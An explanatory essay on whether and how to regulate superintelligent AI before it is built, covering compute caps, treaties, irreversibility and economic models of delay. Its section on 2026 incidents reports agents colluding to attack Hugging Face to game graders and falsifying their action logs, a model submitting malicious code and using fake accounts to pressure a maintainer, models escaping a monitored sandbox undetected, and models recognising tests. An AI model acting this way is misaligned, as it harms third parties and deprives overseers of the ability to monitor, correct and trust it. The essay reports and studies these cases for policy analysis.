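# Regulating dangerous AI before it exists

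## What it means to control a technology before it exists

Regulating dangerous AI before it exists means setting rules that stop or shape an AI system before it is built. Most supporters have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built one yet, though several leading AI companies say they mean to. Some researchers, politicians and campaigners argue that governments must act before one succeeds, because it would be too late to start overseeing a superintelligence after it is built. Critics answer that nobody can write sensible rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet, or that such rules would do more harm than good.

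A town can deal with unsafe buildings in two ways. It can require a permit, so that an engineer checks the drawings before construction starts, or it can let people build what they like and have the courts make the builder pay if the roof falls in. The permit is control in advance (lawyers say "ex ante"), which applies before anyone builds or uses something, while the lawsuit is control after the fact, which applies to a thing or a harm that already exists. Most towns use both, which is sensible because a builder who fears a lawsuit takes more care over the drawings. But a lawsuit only works if someone survives to bring it and the builder is still solvent and within reach of a court.

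Proposals for AI often combine permits and lawsuits as well. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks for permits in the form of legal caps on the computation that goes into an AI system, and safety guarantees before anyone develops the most capable ones. He also wants lawsuits over the most dangerous systems to follow strict liability, meaning that the developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness.

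### Where a rule can take hold

An AI system takes months to make, and what a regulator could inspect changes along the way.

During research, there is little to inspect except people, papers and code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) nevertheless proposes rules for this stage. It is a draft treaty by a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk that superintelligence would cause human extinction. States would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence and look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers. The treaty covers research because better algorithms let the same chips produce a more capable model, so a limit on computation alone would become weaker over time.

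Chips are easier to control because inspectors can count them. The first and largest part of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so a rule can govern who buys them and where they go. The draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would apply to a small company's server room as well as a giant data centre.

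The next step is training. An AI model is essentially a list of billions or trillions of numbers called weights, and training finds good values for them. Aguirre gives the example of a network that labels pictures. The network assigns a probability to each possible label, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the correct label would get a higher probability next time. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models are first trained in much the same way, except that they learn to predict text.

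The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, each called a FLOP. Aguirre estimated that the leading models of early 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do as many.

When a training run starts, there is a building full of chips, a store of data, a program, and a list of weights that cannot yet do anything useful. Any dangerous system the run might produce does not exist yet. A compute threshold applies at this stage because it covers any training run above a certain size. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public when they wrote, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train. They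 set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model.

When training ends, the system exists as a file of weights that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Running a finished model is called inference. The computer uses the weights to answer a request, such as one for a travel plan. The developer's own staff do this first, often well before any customer. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) write that companies often run internal versions that comply with any request, without the refusals that customers meet. Companies may also let a model change experimental code or start new training runs. The head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had by then reported that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. Outsiders see almost none of this internal use, because there are no customers to complain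 and no product for a journalist to test. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out which internal systems exist. Yet most legal duties on AI developers begin only at release.

A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, in which case it can still filter the requests, change the model or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall them after that, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

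After a model is released, the remaining controls are mostly monitoring, incident reports and lawsuits, along with rules on who may run it and for what. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares rules on training with rules on inference and shows how much harder the inference rules are to enforce. A firm that rents out computing power can identify a customer who books thousands of chips for a long training run. But inference involves a large number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs, and checking each one means reading what private users are doing.

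Whether a rule counts as early depends on which danger one fears. A mandatory safety test before release happens after the model exists but before the public can use it. That is early enough for someone worried that criminals will misuse a chatbot. Someone else may worry about misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, in a system that already has access to the company's code. That person would consider the test too late, because the last safe time to act was the start of training.

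Even the start of training is a less clear dividing line than it seems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from later rounds of training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A model can therefore become more capable after the stage that a compute threshold was meant to cover.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of when to control a technology is older than modern AI, and its standard statement comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) lays out the reasoning. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are while they can still change the technology, which is rarely the case. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By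 the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in Collingridge's words.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Groups also form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it going, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, points out.

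Governments face a version of this problem with AI. Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that regulating too little exposes their citizens to risk, while regulating too much may drive innovation abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the problem the "evidence dilemma" because early measures may turn out useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed.

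Collingridge thought that forecasting the effects of a new technology was hopeless, and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. People often cite him as if he had shown that governments should act early, but that was not his conclusion. Croy has a good objection to Collingridge's advice. Keeping a technology correctable takes money and time, and nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thinks foresight is a matter of degree. For example, people could predict far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908.

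This matters for superintelligence because the case for stopping it rests on a forecast. Those who want it stopped argue that enough is already known, or at least suspected, about its harms to justify acting. Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions supports them in one respect, since a government can lift a ban more easily than a company can recall published weights. But it also raises a problem for them, because a mistaken ban is hard to detect when nobody can see what would have been invented without it, such as a new medicine.

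### From relinquishment to prohibition

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early demand to leave some technologies undeveloped. In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), he worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, largely because their products might copy themselves. He concluded that defences against them would not be ready in time, or would be as dangerous as the threat. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the technologies that are too dangerous. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, but he recognised that the new technologies would be harder to police because companies were developing them for commercial use.

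*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) replied to Joy within weeks, dismissing relinquishment as unrealistic, and that has remained a common answer. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, took up Joy's question again and applied it to advanced AI. Maas thought people were usually too pessimistic about restraint, though he did not expect it to be easy.

By then the companies were discussing the problem themselves. Two months after an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, three of OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that "we can't just be reactive". They suggested an international authority with powers to inspect the largest projects, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, and perhaps an agreed limit on how fast capabilities could grow each year. But they opposed trying to stop superintelligence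 altogether, arguing that this would require something like worldwide surveillance and might still fail.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement asking for such a stop. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures that day, and tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mix of early signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

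The institute also released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president then announced that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, a figure that seems to come from subtracting the 5 per cent from 100. But people can decline to support unregulated development without opposing a race, so 64 per cent is the better measure of support for the statement.

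The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His reading is generous, since the statement's main word is "prohibition", but it fits the two conditions, which work like a building permit with a very demanding test. The statement leaves open who would run the test, how anyone would measure a scientific consensus, and at what stage of development a project would have to stop. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is one attempt to fill those gaps.

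Campaigners continued to press governments through 2026. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". The next day, Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) welcomed the leaders' talk of pacing and coordination but called for practical measures.

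The demand for a prohibition combines separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject another. One claim is that oversight after creation would come too late, which depends on how, and how quickly, a superintelligence would act. Another is that control in advance can work, and the evidence on that concerns chips, inspectors and rival states. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders agreed that waiting for harm was a mistake but doubted that anyone could enforce a stop. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but concede that the political will is missing.

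The treaty also has to be worth its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They accept all this because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who put the chance at one in a million could agree with them on every detail about chips and inspectors and still reject the treaty.

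## Why oversight may come too late once the system exists

People usually make dangerous technologies safer by trial and error. After a plane crash, investigators find the part that failed, and regulators ground similar planes until the airlines have replaced it. People die along the way, but the method works as long as others survive each accident and can do something different afterwards. In the 2002 paper "Existential Risks", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it fails for existential risks, which he defined as those that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Nobody would get a second chance to manage such a risk, so Bostrom wanted people to look ahead and act first. He also doubted that existing institutions would cope, because they had developed through experience with disasters that people survived.

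Bostrom's long list of such risks included superintelligence. He imagined people telling a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turning the solar system into a calculating device and killing the person who had asked.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction, a passage that Scher and colleagues quote at the start of their draft treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that programmers don't write a model's aims into it, and that nobody can work out from the weights why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Developers can only watch how the model behaves and train it again if they dislike what they see. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is safe only with systems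 too weak to do lasting damage. They argue that the first system strong enough to overpower humanity would also be the first real test of the method at that level, and that if it failed, nobody would be able to try again.

Put together, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone could build an AI system capable of causing human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, and nobody knows how to make sure that it wouldn't.
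2. Once the system existed, people might be unable to correct it or withdraw it.
3. People might get no clear warning while they could still stop.
4. Therefore the decisive control has to come before anyone builds the system.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain about the first two premises. The case made in most of the policy writing requires much less certainty, because governments have a reason to act early if there is a fair chance that all three premises are true.

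### How governments could lose the ability to intervene

Premise 2, that people might be unable to correct or withdraw the system, has the most detailed support. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that would make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI development once they had come to see it as too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky, Soares and Scher, so they are not independent sources. But much of the argument is about files and chips, and readers can check that part without sharing the institute's views on extinction.

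Suppose a company trains a model, decides it is dangerous and deletes it. The company may know the model is gone, but a rival government can't confirm it. Anyone with access can copy a model like any other file, and the weights of the leading published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also produces many copies, because the developer runs the model on many chips at once and saves intermediate versions. An employee could have taken one of those copies before inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

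Once a dangerous model exists, the main problem is proving that it has been deleted, and this is hardest between states. A government that trusts its own companies could accept their word that they deleted a model, and it might really be gone. Two governments that distrust each other would have to keep searching each other's computers for a model that might no longer exist.

The search would be difficult because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The draft treaty would allow up to 16 unmonitored chips, which are useless for training a frontier model with today's methods but could quite possibly run a finished one. Because running a model takes so few chips, a developer can also run many copies. If each copy needed 16 chips, the 100,000 chips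 used to train the model could run about 6,000 copies at once.

Stolen weights that have spread are as hard to recall as published ones. A system that could operate without human help would be even harder to contain, because it might acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a report by the research organisation RAND on possible countermeasures, which include high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses. As Barnett notes, though, a system could spread in this way and still be much too weak to do large-scale harm.

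A model that never leaves the company can also make later control harder, because the company's staff can use it for AI research. If it is good at the work, its successor arrives sooner and helps build the next model, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. They think such a loop could then produce a system well above human level within months or a few years. Much of the research would consist of running the existing model to find better algorithms, so a threshold on training compute would not apply to it.

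For this reason, Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" even if it could do no great harm itself, as long as it could substantially help people build a model that could, or someone could modify it to do so. This definition is very broad, since AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and nobody has established how much help counts as substantial. Barnett treats existing systems as falling outside the definition, but supporters of early control should be able to say what would make a model qualify.

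Testing a model before it does any damage may not reveal that it is dangerous, because a test only shows how the model behaves in tests. A model with aims of its own would have a reason to behave well while it was weak or being watched, and to act differently once it could achieve those aims. This could arise without anyone designing it, because trainers reward the good behaviour they can see, and a model that behaves well only under observation earns the same reward as one that always behaves well. The two would also get the same results in any test they both recognised as a test.

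Governments could also lose the political ability to restrain AI even if they keep the technical means. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, the immediate losses from restraining it grow and become easier to see. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Barnett would let people keep using existing models that are safe enough, which would avoid some of these losses, but not those of the investors.

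Barnett sorts the 15 developments by how hard they would be to undo:

| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can operate by itself; algorithms keep improving; new methods, or longer running of models, make training limits ineffective |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; developers learn to train large models across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
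| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter or punish violations |

Some of Barnett's judgements in this sorting are open to dispute, but better algorithms and new methods belong in the top row because people can't unlearn them. They also weaken future control even if nobody has yet built a dangerous system. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. If progress continued at the slow rate, developers could train an equally capable model under the limit in a little over four years. At the fast rate, they could do it in less than 14 months. So a government that waits may lose some of its power to act later, even if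 every company behaves carefully in the meantime.

The last safe moment to intervene would be hard to identify. According to Barnett, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a model could start a runaway process of AI research. Governments may not recognize a point of no return until they have passed it.

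Barnett's recommendations are fairly modest given how alarming the argument is. Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, require companies to report what their models can do, and start talking to their rivals. None of this would halt development. Someone who doubts premise 1, that a system capable of causing extinction is possible, could still support all of it to keep open the option of halting.

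### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It meant to keep the agents completely apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and that investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety group.

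The agents attacked Hugging Face for a rather petty purpose, mostly to find out how the automatic marking worked. Many of them had received tasks that were impossible because of an accident in the test's design, and they wanted a pass mark anyway. Some also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that investigators checked contained small falsifications. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a short summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The behaviour was still misaligned, since OpenAI had intended none of it and the agents' written reasoning shows that they joined the attack despite recognising that it lay outside their tasks.

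The model behind most of the activity in the incident was internal, so rules that begin at release would not have covered it. The incident also went on for some time. OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards during training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July, the last day the investigators examined.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the scope, and the team spent six days there and used AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, for much of the reading. The team did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. But METR stands by its findings, took no payment for the work, and had more than a thousand complete records to examine.

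The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine hacking test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the worst case, AISI (2026) found, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

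The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution. AISI told Cyber Daily that this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Its staff had been unsure whether a model with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to manipulate people.

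In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation to see whether the model had simply misunderstood the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A developer who had tested Mythos 5 by asking it about harm could have got the right answers and still been wrong about how it would behave. In earlier work on a milder fault, AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on tasks tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report this when asked.

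If tests beforehand are unreliable, developers need a way to detect harmful behaviour as it happens. They usually have a second AI model monitor the first model's actions and written reasoning as it works, so that it can stop the first model before it does harm. In May, AISI warned that the conditions that make this kind of oversight possible would probably erode unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

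Monitors have been able to read models' reasoning because models needed to write it out to solve hard problems. However, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. OpenAI disclosed the change, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes its description of Astra as showing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

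AISI also let models try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of the rounds, so if it tried in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about one round in six. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

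Models also increasingly recognise tests. In an alignment test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in such a test. This makes good test results less informative, as the argument predicts, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. Testers have no obvious way to correct for this.

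### Gradual progress and ordinary repair

None of these systems came close to being unstoppable, which reassures people who expect AI to improve gradually. They reject premise 3, that there might be no clear warning. They argue that a model that can deceive and hack a little should appear well before one that can defeat a whole society. People will notice its failed attempts, and developers will be able to practise on a long series of slightly more capable models. The events of July 2026 fit this view quite well. The agents at OpenAI seriously misbehaved over test scores, and the whole industry heard about it. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. If warnings arrive in such numbers, trial and error may keep working, because there will always be a weaker system to learn from.

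Defenders of early control accept that there are warnings but doubt that these reveal the most important problems. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, developers could not learn the most important lessons by practicing on weak models. AI research done by AI could also speed up the development of new models, leaving developers a few weeks instead of a year to learn from each one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers are already struggling because models come quickly and the computing power to test them is expensive.

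The record so far favors the gradualists. But it includes no system that could have resisted a determined attempt to shut it down, so no one can infer from it how the first such system would behave. The warnings have also been somewhat unclear. Newer Claude models attacked less often when researchers repeated AISI's July scenario. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), and it may be better training or greater awareness of being in a test. If the reason is better training, a government could relax a little, but if the models are more aware of being tested, it would have lost some of its ability to detect the problem.

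The response to the incidents supports an objection to premise 2, which holds that nobody could correct or withdraw the system. AISI acted much as an airline regulator would have after finding a fault. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests. By 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery on 28 July, it was able to resume most of them, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still going on.

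It is less clear that the models improved as well. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The simulations ran with the safeguards off, so they measured what the model attempts, not what a customer could get it to do. Even so, the behaviour became more common in OpenAI's models in the same season that it became less common in another company's. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, and the AISI results are roughly consistent with that.

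The defenders' more basic answer is that the July repairs were possible because of where the systems were. OpenAI and AISI ran the agents on computers they controlled, and nobody had published the models' weights. Premise 2 concerns a system that resists correction, or one whose copies nobody can find. The incidents show that organisations can repair ordinary failures, although OpenAI was slow to do so, but they are weak evidence about the kind of failure Premise 2 describes. They do support a narrower claim that matters for lawmakers, which is that oversight that begins when a product goes on sale is already late for some risks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

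### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan question premise 1, that a single AI system could bring about a permanent disaster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI will transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They attribute the opposite view, that superintelligence will overcome every such obstacle, to many heads of AI companies, and call it "technological determinism". Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the background in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a separate species.

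If Kapoor and colleagues are right, great intelligence would not be enough to destroy a society. A hostile system would also need money, equipment, laboratories and much human cooperation, and banks, police forces, engineers and other AI systems could get in its way at every stage. It might do terrible damage, but the damage would be limited and people would recover. They therefore want a broad set of defences, of which model alignment is only one part. They say resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover, is the most neglected part and should become central. They also think institutions need serious reform before they can play this role.

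Resilience also has practical advantages over prohibition. Better computer security and a stronger public health system make a country safer whether the danger comes from a rogue AI, a criminal or a hostile state. A country can make these improvements without anyone else's agreement, whereas a ban on superintelligence achieves little if one capable country ignores it.

The defenders can accept most of this. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and even engineered diseases. They make an exception for systems that stop being tools and become able to disempower humanity permanently. They would say ordinary resilience fails against such a system because, as Bostrom argued in 2002, people built their institutions by recovering from disasters, and humanity could not recover from this one. A superintelligence, unlike a flood, could also study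 the defences built against it. Society's dependence on AI would make matters worse, because people can't easily switch off a system that runs their hospitals and power stations.

Slow adoption of AI in the rest of the economy may do little to delay a model that is improving its successor. A hospital may take years to adopt a new tool because it has to retrain doctors and satisfy regulators, but AI research takes place inside AI companies, on computers they already own, under managers who are eager to speed it up. These companies still have to wait for experiments to finish and new chips to arrive, and those delays might be long.

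The two sides most need evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. Kapoor and colleagues do not dismiss recursive self-improvement, and they have founded a research organisation that will study its prospects and bottlenecks. If the speed-up is modest, there will probably be time to learn from weaker systems and strengthen defences, and the case for stopping development in advance becomes much weaker. If it is large, a company could go from a manageable model to an unmanageable one before outsiders finish investigating the first. Measurements of the speed-up would therefore be more useful than another incident like those of July. Governments don't yet have good ones, so for now they have to decide how to weigh the risk of an irreversible mistake against the drawbacks of acting too soon.

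## Weighing the cost of acting too early against acting too late

In the 1970s, economists studied a similar choice about whether to develop wild land. Suppose a government can dam a valley now, or leave it alone and decide again in ten years. Nobody knows how much people will value the valley by then. The government can still build the dam later if it waits, but it can't get the valley back once it has built. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits favours building too strongly in such cases, because it ignores what the government might learn by waiting. Claude Henry published much the same idea that year.

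The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. Even someone with no particular dislike of risk should count it when deciding whether to wait. But it exists only if the decision is hard to reverse and the delay will teach people something.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe AI system would bring 100 units of benefit, a dangerous one would do 1,000 units of harm, and the chance that the system is dangerous is 5 per cent. The average value of building it now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so a government that had to choose between building now and never building should build.

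Now suppose the government can also wait. Waiting makes every later result, good or bad, count for 5 per cent less. If the system is dangerous, researchers have an even chance of finding out during the wait, in which case the government cancels the project. The chance of building a dangerous system therefore falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and waiting is worth 0.95 × (95 − 25) = 66.5. If the researchers could learn nothing, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 45 = 42.75, which is less than building at once. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without the chance to learn, which is 23.75.

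Researchers need only about a 5 per cent chance of discovering a real danger for waiting to be as good as building now. If they would discover half of all dangers, waiting is better even when danger is unlikely, as long as its chance is above about 1 per cent.

The result changes if people can stop most of the harm after the system is built. If they could stop 90 per cent of it, the loss from a dangerous system would be 100 instead of 1,000. Building now would then be worth 90 and waiting 87.9. Even a perfect test would raise the value of waiting only to 90.25. People who agree on the chance of danger, and on how bad it would be at first, can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about waiting if they disagree about whether anyone could correct or withdraw a dangerous system.

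### Learning by building

The example assumes that researchers learn while nobody builds anything, but much of what they know about AI models comes from building and using them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore distinguishes two ways of learning. A company learns by doing when it trains a larger model, or sells a model to more customers, and sees what happens. It learns by waiting when it keeps the technology at the same scale and observes it over time, since some effects, like certain side effects of a drug, appear only after years. Learning by doing is risky because the company may be unable to reverse the expansion, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

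In their mathematical model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. The company is more willing to gamble than society is, because it collects an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell what else the company knows or exactly how willing it is to gamble.

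The regulator could tax the technology, cap it, or combine the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap they call an adaptive speed limit. Using only its own information, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology by each date if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go further. Below the limit, the company pays no tax and chooses how far to scale up. The regulator raises the limit after good news and leaves it unchanged after bad news.

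The first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than steer the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit always delivers at least as much. The company may choose to stay below the limit, but because it likes gambling more than society does, it will do so only when that is good for society too.

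The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A regulator might announce a tax and then prefer to change it once the company has scaled up. A company that expects this can hurry or stall in order to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with the same guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. (This proof assumes that the technology has a finite number of levels.)

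These results are strong, but they depend on strong assumptions. The model has one company and no rivals at home or abroad. The regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and can enforce the limit perfectly. The company is also never more cautious than society, which seems fair for an AI company in a race but perhaps not for one that is very worried about lawsuits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would monitor it.

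The theorems also don't settle how fast is too fast. A regulator who thought the next step might be fatal would calculate a limit of no further growth, at least for now. Someone who wants a prohibition and someone who wants slightly slower product launches could accept the same mathematics and still disagree about the numbers.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, had already argued for going slowly, using a simpler account of learning. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

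In this model, society learns about the risk only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if so, it would take ten years on average to arrive. After ten years without one, they should put the chance at about 27 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt the technology in a few sectors first, then speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage.

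They also find that a technology which improves faster can call for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when later growth will be large. If governments cannot tax each sector according to its risk, they may do well to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

How much people can learn from a year without harm depends on the danger. Ten years without serious harm from chatbots in schools would be good evidence about their safety. But ten years without a disaster from superintelligence would show very little if nobody had built it. Before it is built, people learn from waiting only if researchers use the time to study weaker systems or develop better theory. Koh and Sanguanmoo's approach fits this case better because it lets what people learn depend on how far the technology has advanced.

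### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom argued in 2002 for acting before an existential risk arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he examines the harm that delay could do. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence that worked as hoped might prevent most of these deaths. He compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He deliberately considers only the interests of people alive now, not those of future generations.

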